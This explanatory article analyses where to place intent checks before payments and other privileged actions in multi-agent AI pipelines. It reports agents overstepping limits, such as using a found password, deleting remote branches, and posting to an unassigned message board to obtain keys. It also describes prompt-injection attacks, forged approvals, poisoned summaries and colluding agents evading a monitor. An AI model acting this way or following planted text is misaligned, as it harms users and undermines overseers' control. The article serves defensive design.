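# Where to verify intent before privileged actions in multi-agent AI systems

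## What does it mean to verify intent, and where in a chain of agents can it be done?

Verifying intent means checking, before an AI system acts, that the user asked for or approved the action, including its actual recipient, amount or file name. This becomes difficult when several AI agents share a job, because the agent that pays the bill or deletes the file may never have received the user's own words.

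An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps and can call tools, which are ordinary software such as a database, a mail program or a payment interface. The model itself produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to actions. Developers give the model definitions of the available tools. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A host program executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step. Many tool calls only read data. A privileged action is one whose effects matter and are hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion, an external message or a change of access rights.

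In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or a conventional program, receives the user's request, splits it into tasks and gives them to other agents. A subagent is an agent that gets its task from another agent rather than from the user. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, result or summary to another, and agents earlier in the chain are upstream of later ones. Handoffs lose information. Surapani and colleagues point out that the orchestrator may summarise the request, the subagent may get only part of the summary, and the subagent's tool call may carry a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

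Suppose a user writes, "Validate the vendor invoices and prepare the payment batch, but pay nothing until I approve." The orchestrator sends the invoices to an invoice reader, which extracts payees, amounts and notes. A reviewer checks the extracted data. A payment agent assembles the batch and can call a payment tool, which sends orders to a bank service. One invoice contains a false statement that the account holder has already approved payment.

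This is prompt injection: text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone other than its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who submits a CV with a hidden instruction telling the model that scores it to approve the application. The attack works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, without separating instructions from data. The invoice is subtler than the CV because it contains no command and contradicts nothing the user said. It states that the user's condition for payment has been met.

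An action can also go against what the user intended when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an automatic approval system for the company's coding agent. It lists honest mistakes and "overeager" behaviour among the causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have allowed, such as using a password it happened to find.

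### Identity, permission, provenance and intent

Any privileged action raises four separate questions: who is asking (identity), what that party may do (permission), where each claim came from (provenance), and whether the user wanted this action now (intent). It is easy to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another.

Authentication establishes which person, program or agent is making a request. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that every current mechanism authenticates a container, such as a token or a certificate, and does not establish what the agent behind it will do next. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes this instruction to a finance subagent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid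 credential, identifies the caller correctly and pays, although the user had asked for a summary.

Permission covers what an authenticated party may do, and it usually lasts longer than a single task. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Its credentials allowed the deletion, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Permission and intent can also differ in office software. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may hold rights both to read and to export data because the organisation approves both for some workflows, but those rights do not show whether the current request called for an export.

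An agent can know where its instructions and data came from and still not know what the user wants. Another of Anthropic's users said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job whose name matched best and tried to delete it. The instruction did come from the user and the job's identifier did come from the cluster, but the agent had chosen the target, and the job could have belonged to somebody else. An attacker can cause the same problem deliberately. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) gave a compromised reviewing component the key it used to sign approvals. Its forged approvals then carried genuine signatures, so checking signatures alone did not stop them.

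*Bounded Agents* (2026) separates intent from permission by asking whether an action is relevant to the declared task. In its design, the person who starts a session declares an objective, the resources and types of action it needs, and the resources that are off limits. If the agent's permission covers all the declared resources and action types, every action that passes the intent test is also permitted, but many permitted actions fail it, so the test can only narrow what the agent may do.

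A declaration is still not the same as what the person wanted, and some researchers think "verify" is too strong a word here. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish conformance with rules from fidelity to intent. A program can predict whether a payment will stay under budget and confirm afterwards whether it did. It can't confirm that the payment matched the user's intent, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind, and later feedback mostly shows whether the user tolerated the outcome. Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of the match with intent.

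The objection is right about "clean up old branches", where a checker has to guess what the user meant. It is much weaker for "pay nothing until I approve", because the user has stated a condition that a program can partly check by looking up whether an approval of this batch exists. Whether a reply of "looks good" to a draft of the batch counts as approval is still a matter of interpretation. Most real requests combine facts a program can look up with questions of interpretation, so a check may be exact on one part and a guess on the rest.

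### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

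Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler could not refuse all file names in SYSX, since somebody with legitimate access might want output there, and a special rule for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. He concluded that the compiler was at fault because it ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from Tymshare, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a component like this compiler, which somebody without the necessary authority can lead into using its own.

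Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the program a capability for the destination file, and the user in this case had none for the billing file.

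The same problem recurs in agents, with ordinary prose in place of file names. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The security firm Quarkslab demonstrated this with a medical assistant whose tool fetched records for whatever patient number the model supplied. A patient who asked for someone else's record got it. The testers then told the model, in its standing instructions, to open only the logged-in patient's records. The direct request now failed, but a hidden comment in an uploaded web page still got the model to fetch the other record. The testers fixed the vulnerability by changing the tool to take the patient number from the login session instead of from the model.

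According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the failure between agents depends on the receiving agent treating an upstream request as sanctioned. An article on delegation from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a chain much like the invoice chain, in which a payer instructs a bookkeeping agent, which instructs a banking agent. The article says the banking agent needs to know only that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. This is sound advice on who should hold which privileges, but it does not protect the user with the false invoice, whose payment agent also receives its request from an authorised reviewer. The article itself acknowledges that agents can prove who they are and still do things no human authorised.

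Hardy's remedy also applies only in part. Checking whose authority was in use would have stopped the Tymshare user, who had no right to overwrite the billing file. But the user with the invoices does have the right to pay from the account, so a check that traces the payback to that user would confirm the authority but would not detect that the user has not yet decided to use it. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises them to limit what a successful attack can achieve.

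### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

What makes a check trustworthy is an older question still. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account. His panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user or program may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

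- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a real system failed these requirements. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that hardware check suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system was also too large to serve as the monitor itself. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

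Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement that the check always run "complete mediation", which is now its usual name: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the invoice example, an approval of Monday's batch should not release that batch if somebody altered it on Tuesday.

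Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles fit the example closely. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses an action unless it has been permitted, so a payment with no recorded approval does not go out. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different parties, to open one lock. "Pay nothing until I approve" is a rule of this kind because the agents prepare the batch and the user holds the second key. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a design that breaks one needs a closer look.

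All of this was about authority. Anderson pictured the monitor's list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might touch, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The cell for the payment agent and the bank account would contain "pay" whether or not the user had approved a batch that day. A check on intent therefore also needs evidence of intent to compare the action with, such as the original request, a policy derived from it, a signed token, a summary by another agent or a recorded approval.

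### Deciding and enforcing

A language model can read such evidence, but it falls far short of Anderson's third requirement because nobody can analyse a large model completely. It can still take part in the check, because one component can judge an action and another can stop it. The IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1999), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, makes this distinction for admitting traffic to a network. It defines a policy decision point as the place "where policy decisions are made" and a policy enforcement point as the place where they "are actually enforced". The published version is Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000).

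Bhatia and Neuman consider the separation of decision from enforcement one of the field's settled principles. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by treating a model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system must authorise and be able to block. The enforcement point can then be a short program that holds the call until it receives a verdict from a fixed rule, a second model or a person.

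Anthropic's coding agent contains both arrangements. A classifier, itself a language model, reads the user's messages and the pending tool call and decides whether to approve the call. Rejected calls do not run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this automatic approval is the default for the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The same classifier also reviews a subagent's actions when the subagent returns its results. If it finds a problem, the system adds a warning to the results but still delivers them, so that handoff has a decision point but no enforcement point.

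### The places on the invoice chain

A check on the payment itself must happen in the short interval between an agent proposing the payment and the bank acting on it. Bhatia and Neuman call the end of this interval the commit point. After that, nobody can simply abort the action, so any failure needs compensation. An earlier check examines a plan, task or summary, when the final payee and amount may not exist yet.

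Surapani and colleagues list six places for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to the service that owns the resource. Anthropic's design adds a scan of incoming material and checks at the handoffs. The invoice chain has twelve possible places to check, including a reviewing agent and a person.

| Place on the chain | What a check there can see |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator, while it plans | The user's full request and the proposed division of tasks, before any agent has opened an invoice. |
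| Handoff from the orchestrator to a subagent | The wording of the task, side by side with the request behind it. |
| Input to the invoice reader | The raw text of each invoice, including the false statement. |
| Handoff from the invoice reader to the reviewer | The reader's summary and, if the system supplies a log, the actions the reader took. |
| Reviewer | The summary and whatever part of the user's request upstream agents passed on. |
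| Handoff from the reviewer to the payment agent | The reviewer's verdict and the instruction that accompanies it. |
| Guard beside the payment agent | The name of the tool and the proposed payee, amount and account, plus the user's messages if the system forwards them. |
| Wrapper around the payment tool | The exact arguments that the tool is about to execute, and any approval record the wrapper can look up. |
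| Gateway or server that hosts the payment tool | The requested operation, the account and the credential or token that came with the call. |
| Sandbox or operating system | The running process and its connection to the bank, without the meaning of the payment. |
| Person, before release | The details that the approval screen displays, which the person can compare with what they wanted. |
| Bank service | The payment order, the holder of the credential and the limits on the account. |

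The information available to a check also depends on how the system labels messages. In Anthropic's subagents, the orchestrator's instruction occupies the slot that normally holds the user's message, so a task the orchestrator chose itself looks fully authorised. Anthropic gives this as its reason for checking at delegation, when the task can still be recognised as an agent's choice. In a payment agent built the same way, the orchestrator's instruction to "pay the batch" would appear as a user message.

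## What happens to a check when an agent before it is compromised?

An agent is compromised when an attacker controls or steers its outputs, whether through planted text, poisoned memory or altered code. In the invoice chain, the false statement that the account holder has already approved payment could compromise the invoice reader. Everything the reader writes afterwards may serve the attacker, including the summary the reviewer relies on. A check contains the compromise if it still blocks every unapproved payment.

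### How planted text redirects a chain of agents

An attacker can cause a payment without reaching the agent that holds the payment tool. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, whose agents browse the web, read files and run code for a user. These agents send status reports, such as error messages, along with their results. In most of the set-ups, an orchestrator uses the reports to choose which agent works next. The researchers planted content that imitated such a report. An honest agent passed it on, and the orchestrator treated it as that agent's own report and gave the work to an agent that could run the attacker's code.

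When the content came from a web page, the attack succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of trials across models, depending on the framework and orchestrator. It succeeded every time for some pairings of model and orchestrator. Ordinary prompt injection almost never got the same systems to run harmful code. Caution in the individual agents did not help much. In one trial, an agent refused to write harmful code, a second agent wrote it with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

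Those trials used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, models from 2024, and results on newer models vary widely. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single agent with a team, using the same task, tools and browser. The attack uses only web page content to make agents hand a task back and forth endlessly. It had no effect on single agents, but it succeeded in an average of 80% of trials against teams built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 92% of trials. An endless loop stalls the work but makes no payments, so this attack is less serious than one that runs an attacker's code. Still, it shows that outside content could steer handoffs on models released well after 2024.

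In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, nearly all with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. When that cause was an instruction planted in something the agent read, five newer models did harm in 0% to 28% of runs. Multi-agent incidents were easier to reproduce. Seven of the nine rebuilds confirmed the reported cause, though not all of them involved an attacker.

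An attack's success rate and damage also depend on where the attacker gets in. In the tests in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage per success, because the orchestrator directs all the other agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes an attack in which a single planted text compromises several agents behind an orchestrator and gets them to leak data together.

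A better model therefore lowers the chance of compromise, but by an amount that varies between attacks and is hard to predict. It is safer to assume that any agent that reads outside material may be compromised, and to ask what a check needs to still work if that happens.

### Four conditions for containment

Suppose a payment goes out that the user never approved, although the chain contains a check that should have stopped it. There are only a few ways in which a compromised agent can have brought this about. The payment may have reached the bank without passing the check. If it did pass, the attacker may have produced the verdict. If an honest component produced the verdict, that component may have relied on evidence from the attacker. And if the evidence was sound, the system may have executed a different payment from the one that the check approved. Closing off these possibilities gives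 four conditions:

- Coverage: every path from the compromised agent to the action passes through the check.
- Independence: the compromised agent does not run the check.
- Evidence: the compromised agent can neither write the evidence that the check reads nor hold a key that the check trusts.
- Match: the system executes exactly what the check examined.

When all four conditions hold, the attacker can propose any payment but can't decide whether it goes out. Any unapproved payment that still goes out is due to an error in the check itself, such as a badly written rule or a wrong judgement.

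Most of these conditions restate Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, applied to a system in which the requests are prose. Coverage is his requirement that the monitor run on every reference. Independence and evidence together specify what counts as tampering when a check reads messages. Match addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. Current designs tend to list such conditions as assumptions. For example, *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that gives agents limited, signed permissions, assumes that the attacker cannot forge signatures or bypass the interface through which agents call tools.

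All four conditions hold for a wrapper around the payment tool that releases an order only if it finds the user's approval of that exact order in a record that no agent can write. The false statement on the invoice can fool the reader, the reviewer and the payment agent in turn, but the wrapper still stops the order because the record contains no approval. Breaking the conditions one at a time shows what each one does.

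#### Coverage

A compromised payment agent can bypass a working wrapper if it also has a browser logged in to the bank's website. Such second routes can also arise by accident. *Faramesh* (2026), which argues against building checks into the protocol between agents and tools, lists retries, fallbacks, alternative tool bindings and direct calls as ways around them. For example, an orchestrator that switches to an older, unwrapped payment tool after a timeout would create a second route.

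Agents also find routes that their designers left open. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first stage of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, coordinated on an unassigned message board before attacking the platform Hugging Face. In the rebuild, 35 of 70 agents lacked a key they needed for their task, and one line in a configuration file mentioned a shared message board. Eleven of the 35 posted requests there. When the line listed a read-only copy instead, none posted. Another run added a rule against messaging other workers, and its prompt included an extra sentence about scoring. In that run, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. No attacker took part. Coverage therefore requires removing the path, because a written rule against using it does not close it.

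In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that "local protection does not imply path closure". For example, in the kind of attack Triedman and colleagues describe, each handoff can look valid to the agent that receives it, and only someone who traces the whole route can see the violation.

A check can also miss actions on a path it covers because they are worded in an unfamiliar way. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a gate between an agent and the operating system and tested it on 313 cases, many of them disguised dangerous commands. Without the gate, 98.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 30.8% with the gate and its checks on approved files. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits what a command can touch however it is phrased, lowered the rate to 7.7%. The 7.7% figure is based partly on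 a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox, the overall rate was almost the same, but many individual cases had different outcomes.

#### Independence

The easiest way to build the check is to remove the wrapper and write "look up the user's approval before you pay" into the payment agent's instructions. But an attacker who controls the payment agent then controls the lookup too, and can make the agent skip it or ignore the result.

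Such an instruction is weak even when nobody has compromised the model. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had each judge 150 cases five times. They allowed 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. One model treated a bare "please execute this" as authorisation. The models answered identical repeated cases consistently only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

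Assigning the check to a second agent restores its independence from the first, provided the first cannot influence which agent performs it. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If a compromised payment agent can choose its reviewer, or start a new one with instructions it wrote, it effectively decides whether its own request is approved.

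#### Evidence

Now suppose the wrapper stays where it is, but the invoice reader has permission to update the approval record, perhaps because some vendors attach signed purchase orders. The reader copies "account holder has approved payment" from the invoice into the record. The wrapper finds that approval and releases the money, even though it ran on the right order and its code and rule were intact.

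Evidence can fail in this way even when no agent misbehaves. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied checks that derive a list of permitted actions from the user's request. In a long session, the host program replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex put this summary in the position of a user message. A check that looks there for the user's request then reads the summary instead.

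In a payment test, the user had named a payee and later asked to pay the rent, while an attacker's notice in the session listed another account as plain data. When the check derived its policy from the summary, the policy allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. It never allowed that account when the check derived the policy from the user's own words.

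Better summaries can help only up to a limit, for which Fei and colleagues give a proof. Let p_L be the probability that a check admits a payment to the account in a record from a legitimate source, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote the record. For any check that reads only text, with nothing beyond the text to show who wrote which part,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the check reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a check that admits 95% of payments based on legitimate records must also admit at least 85% of those based on forged ones. Injected commands are fairly easy to spot because ordinary records do not contain instructions to the model, and the strongest summarising models did flag them. A forged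 account number, however, looks like any other account number. The false statement on the invoice is closer to the forged account number, since a genuine note of approval could use the same words.

The solution is to record authorship outside the text. In Fei and colleagues' design, software authenticates each user message on arrival and passes it unchanged to the check, while the agent still reads the summary. No attacker's action went through in 40 attacked episodes. An attacker who can tamper with the stored messages can still make the check refuse everything, so the remaining risk is disruption rather than unauthorized actions.

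The condition also applies to keys and rules, not only messages. Anyone with a signing key can write approvals that look genuine, and anyone who can edit the policy can make the check approve almost anything. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that if agents share one policy file, an attacker can weaken the checks on all of them at once. Monitoring may miss the change because all the agents behave alike and the edit resembles an ordinary update.

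#### Match

The check can also fail if the wrapper looks up approvals by batch number. If the user approves batch 12 and the compromised payment agent then replaces an account number in it, the wrapper still finds an approval for batch 12. A less obvious attack leaves the batch unchanged. The order names only the vendor, and the tool looks up the vendor's account when it pays, in a list that the invoice reader can update. If the invoice reader is compromised, it can change Acme's account in that list, and the money will go to the wrong account even though the order still matches the "Pay Acme 4,200 pounds" that the user approved.

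Jing's first gate checked a digest, a short fingerprint, of the action the agent had declared but did not check the file that would run, so an attacker could obtain approval, swap the file and execute it. Another version stopped only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Binding each approval to the file's exact bytes and letting it work only once closed both gaps. Jing found these defects by running attacks, not through design review.

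The data a check examined can change before the action runs, even if no agent changes it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the first study of this problem in language-model agents, used 66 tasks in which a file or a reply from another service could change after the agent had examined it. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Payments are easier to protect than web pages because the wrapper can make a fixed copy of the order, check it and send that same copy to the bank.

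### Where each check fails on the invoice chain

The table below shows what happens to each of eight checks in the invoice chain when one component is compromised and the others are not. It assumes that only the payment tool can reach the bank, that the orchestrator can give a task to any agent, and that every instruction to pay lists the payee, account and amount. A compromised component that acts after the check can start an order the check never examined or alter one it approved, so coverage and match both fail in those cells.

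| Check | Invoice reader compromised | Reviewer compromised | Orchestrator compromised | Payment agent compromised | Payment tool compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator examines its own plan | Fails: coverage, match | Fails: coverage, match | Fails: independence | Fails: coverage, match | Fails: coverage, match |
| Program examines the reader's summary at the handoff to the reviewer | Fails: evidence | Fails: coverage, match | Fails: coverage | Fails: coverage, match | Fails: coverage, match |
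| Reviewer compares the summary with the task it received | Fails: evidence | Fails: independence | Fails: coverage, evidence | Fails: coverage, match | Fails: coverage, match |
| Guard beside the payment agent compares the call with the agent's instruction | Fails: evidence | Fails: evidence | Fails: evidence | Holds | Fails: coverage, match |
| Gateway before the payment tool requires the reviewer's signature on the exact order | Fails: evidence | Fails: evidence | Fails: evidence | Holds | Fails: coverage, match |
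| Wrapper around the payment tool looks up the user's own approval of the exact order | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails: coverage, match |
| Person approves a description that the payment agent wrote | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails: match | Fails: coverage, match |
| Bank asks the user to confirm the order in the bank's own app | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Moving a check later in the chain helps because fewer components can act after it. But the guard and the gateway are both right next to the payment and still fail against a compromised reader, reviewer or orchestrator, because their evidence comes from upstream. An honest reviewer that reads a false summary will sign a false order, and the signature will be valid. (The section on reviewing agents covers how easily summaries mislead reviewers.) The wrapper in the sixth row is only one step later in the chain, and it is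 stronger because it reads something the user wrote.

A compromised tool defeats every check except the bank's, so an operator who cannot trust the payment tool has to put the check after it. In the incidents Wang and colleagues rebuilt, tools and packages that were malicious or had been altered after approval led to harm in 49% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, far more often than planted instructions did.

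In the table, "holds" means only that no payment goes out without the user's approval. If the compromised reader replaces the vendor's account number before the batch reaches the user, the user may approve the wrong account, and the wrapper will then correctly find an approval. Fei and colleagues prove a version of this limit for their own design. When the user lets a document supply a value, authenticating the user's words cannot distinguish a forged document from a real one, so the system has to authenticate the document's source. For invoices, that could mean comparing each account number with a vendor list that the reader cannot change.

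### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

Safin and colleagues tested some of these cells directly. Their pipeline has four parts, each with a counterpart in the invoice chain. The Supervisor, a conventional program, passes every task through the other three in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, the Validator reviews the proposed action, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 e-mail records. The researchers wrote 60 tasks covering 13 types of action, labelled 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran the whole set with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition.

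The defence is at the Executor and has two parts. A signed token ties an approval to one task and can be used only once. A "policy oracle" checks a policy file, independently of the approval, to determine whether the action may touch the resources it names. The Executor acts only if the token is valid and the policy oracle allows the action.

One attack, which they call memory poisoning, replaces the Validator with a routine that forges an approval and signs it with the real key, without calling the language model. The other, agent hijacking, plants a document that falsely states that approval was already given, much as the invoice does. The researchers report two rates to distinguish fooling the reviewer from causing actual damage. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that reach execution. The Judgment Bypass Rate is N_b/N_a, where N_a is the number of attacked trials with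 an unsafe task and N_b is the number of those in which the attack skipped or displaced the Validator's review.

| Attack | Defence | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked | Judgment Bypass Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Planted document | None | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Planted document | Token and policy | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
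| Planted document | Token, policy and Observer | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

When the attacker fully controlled the Validator, the defence at the Executor cut the rate of unsafe actions from 100% to zero. The 100% bypass rate follows from the attack's design, which removes the Validator's judgement, so it confirms only that the Validator stayed compromised while the Executor refused.

Safin and colleagues then tested the token and the policy separately, still against an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone gave the same result as no defence, and the policy alone gave the same result as both together. The evidence condition explains this, because the attacker could write what the token check reads but could not write the policy file. They conclude that a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted. They ran this comparison with a single seed and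 did not test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should matter most.

How much we can conclude from the 0% depends on where the policy came from. In the main runs, it repeated the safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring, so those runs show that the Executor enforces a correct policy but not how to get one. A second policy, a short hand-written list of which actions may touch which resources, did not use the labels. It agreed with them on all 60 tasks and also stopped every unsafe action. But the same people wrote the tasks and the list, and an outsider's policy for an unfamiliar office would probably fit less well.

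That list also checks permission rather than intent. An equivalent list for the invoice chain would let the payment agent pay known vendors, so it would release the unapproved batch. The experiment therefore supports the check's placement and its independence from the reviewer, but it did not test a check on intent.

The planted document caused no unsafe action even without the defence, so these runs cannot show that the defence stops such an attack. But the document's odd claim of approval led the Validator to reject about half of the safe tasks along with the unsafe ones. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% with the token and policy switched on is noise, because those parts can only stop what the Validator has already let through.

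To reduce the number of wrongly blocked tasks, Safin and colleagues put an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same language model, with instructions to delete claims that somebody has already reviewed or approved the task. It cannot approve or block anything. Wrongly blocked tasks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The bypass rate rose slightly, to 4.2% (about three of 72 trials), because deleting those claims removed an obvious reason for the Validator to refuse, and it sometimes approved an unsafe task on its merits. The policy at the Executor stopped those tasks.

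The Observer's results are probably the least likely to hold in other systems. The planted claim was conspicuous, and in a separate test the Observer distinguished 120 clean and attacked cases without error. A careful attacker would write something less obvious. The rate of wrongly blocked tasks without the Observer was also unstable, with a 95% interval from 28.1% to 70.0% over the three seeds. A single model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, filled every role that needed one. Deleting claims of approval also causes a problem on the invoice chain, because some of those claims will be true. A genuine approval has to reach the payment tool by a route other than the text the Observer cleans.

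### What containment leaves open

All four conditions can hold while the check itself is wrong. *AGENTCAP* requires people to write and review its policy, and states that the system cannot make up for a rule that permits too much or a source trusted by mistake. Many losses need no attacker, because the user's intent can get lost on the way to the payment agent. That problem belongs with the choice between the original request and delegated authority.

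The conditions also assume that the defender knows which agents the attacker controls. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model monitor that examined every action of a team of coding agents. When one agent was compromised, the monitor cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 12%, but it also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. When two compromised agents worked together, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's steps can look harmless when the monitor examines them separately. On the invoice chain, a compromised reader might split one false invoice into three small ones and a compromised reviewer might confirm each, so no single payment would look odd.

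Two compromised agents must be treated as one component that can write anything either can write and sign with any key either holds. For example, a gateway might require signatures from two reviewing agents, each of which should sign an order only after finding the user's own approval of it. The gateway stops an unapproved order if one reviewer is compromised, but not if both are. The wrapper that looks up the user's own approval of the exact order still stops it, because neither agent can write that approval record. But if the user sees only one small payment at a time, three approved payments can add up to a loss the user would have refused as a whole.

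Blocking the payment also leaves the compromise in place. Yang and colleagues note that stopping an attack does not undo what it has already written into memories, files, credentials or newly created agents, and they found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention. If the invoice reader entered a false account number in the vendor list before the wrapper stopped this month's batch, next month's order will still contain that number, and the user may well approve it.

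## How much can a check at the orchestrator or between agents do?

In the invoice chain, a check at the orchestrator cannot stop a compromised agent that acts after the check. A filter or contract at each handoff can partly make up for this weakness. The orchestrator check also has some advantages over a check at the payment tool.

### The case for checking early

The orchestrator is the only agent certain to receive the user's own words. When it plans the invoice job, it has the full instruction "pay nothing until I approve", and no agent has opened an invoice yet. A check at this point compares the plan with the request, neither of which the attacker has written. It can catch an honest mistake, such as a plan that goes from reviewing the data to sending the payments without waiting for approval. A guard beside the payment agent that receives only "pay the batch" can't detect the missing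 step.

Some systems are built around this kind of check. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) is a guide to designs in which a model writes a complete plan and a verifier inspects it before anything runs. The verifier can be a person, another language model, a smaller rule-based model or a program that analyses the plan. The main benefit, as described in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), is that the system can reject or revise a bad plan before it has any irreversible effect.

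Early rejection also saves work. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a filter that could stop a job at the user's message, before any model call. Runs containing an attack finished 4.3 times faster on one model and 3.1 times faster on another. If the filter stops a fraction p of runs almost instantly and the other runs take as long as before, the speed-up is less than 1/(1 − p). The saving therefore depends on how many jobs should be rejected. If that is one job in a hundred, the saving is about 1% at most.

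A single check at the orchestrator is also easier to maintain than a separate check for every tool, and it adds less delay. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for agents, points out that long tasks can involve dozens or even hundreds of tool calls in a row, so checking each one would noticeably slow the agent. It instead checks once, just before the agent replies to the user, which would be too late to stop a payment. Delay is a weak reason not to check the payment itself, because the invoice chain may make hundreds of calls that only read data but very few that send money.

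### What an approved plan leaves open

Suppose the orchestrator's plan is to extract the payees and amounts, review them, assemble the batch, wait for approval and pay. Every step is correct, but the attack starts after the check has finished, when the invoice reader opens the invoice with the false statement. Most untrusted content also arrives after the check, because agents read files, web pages and replies from other services while they carry out the plan.

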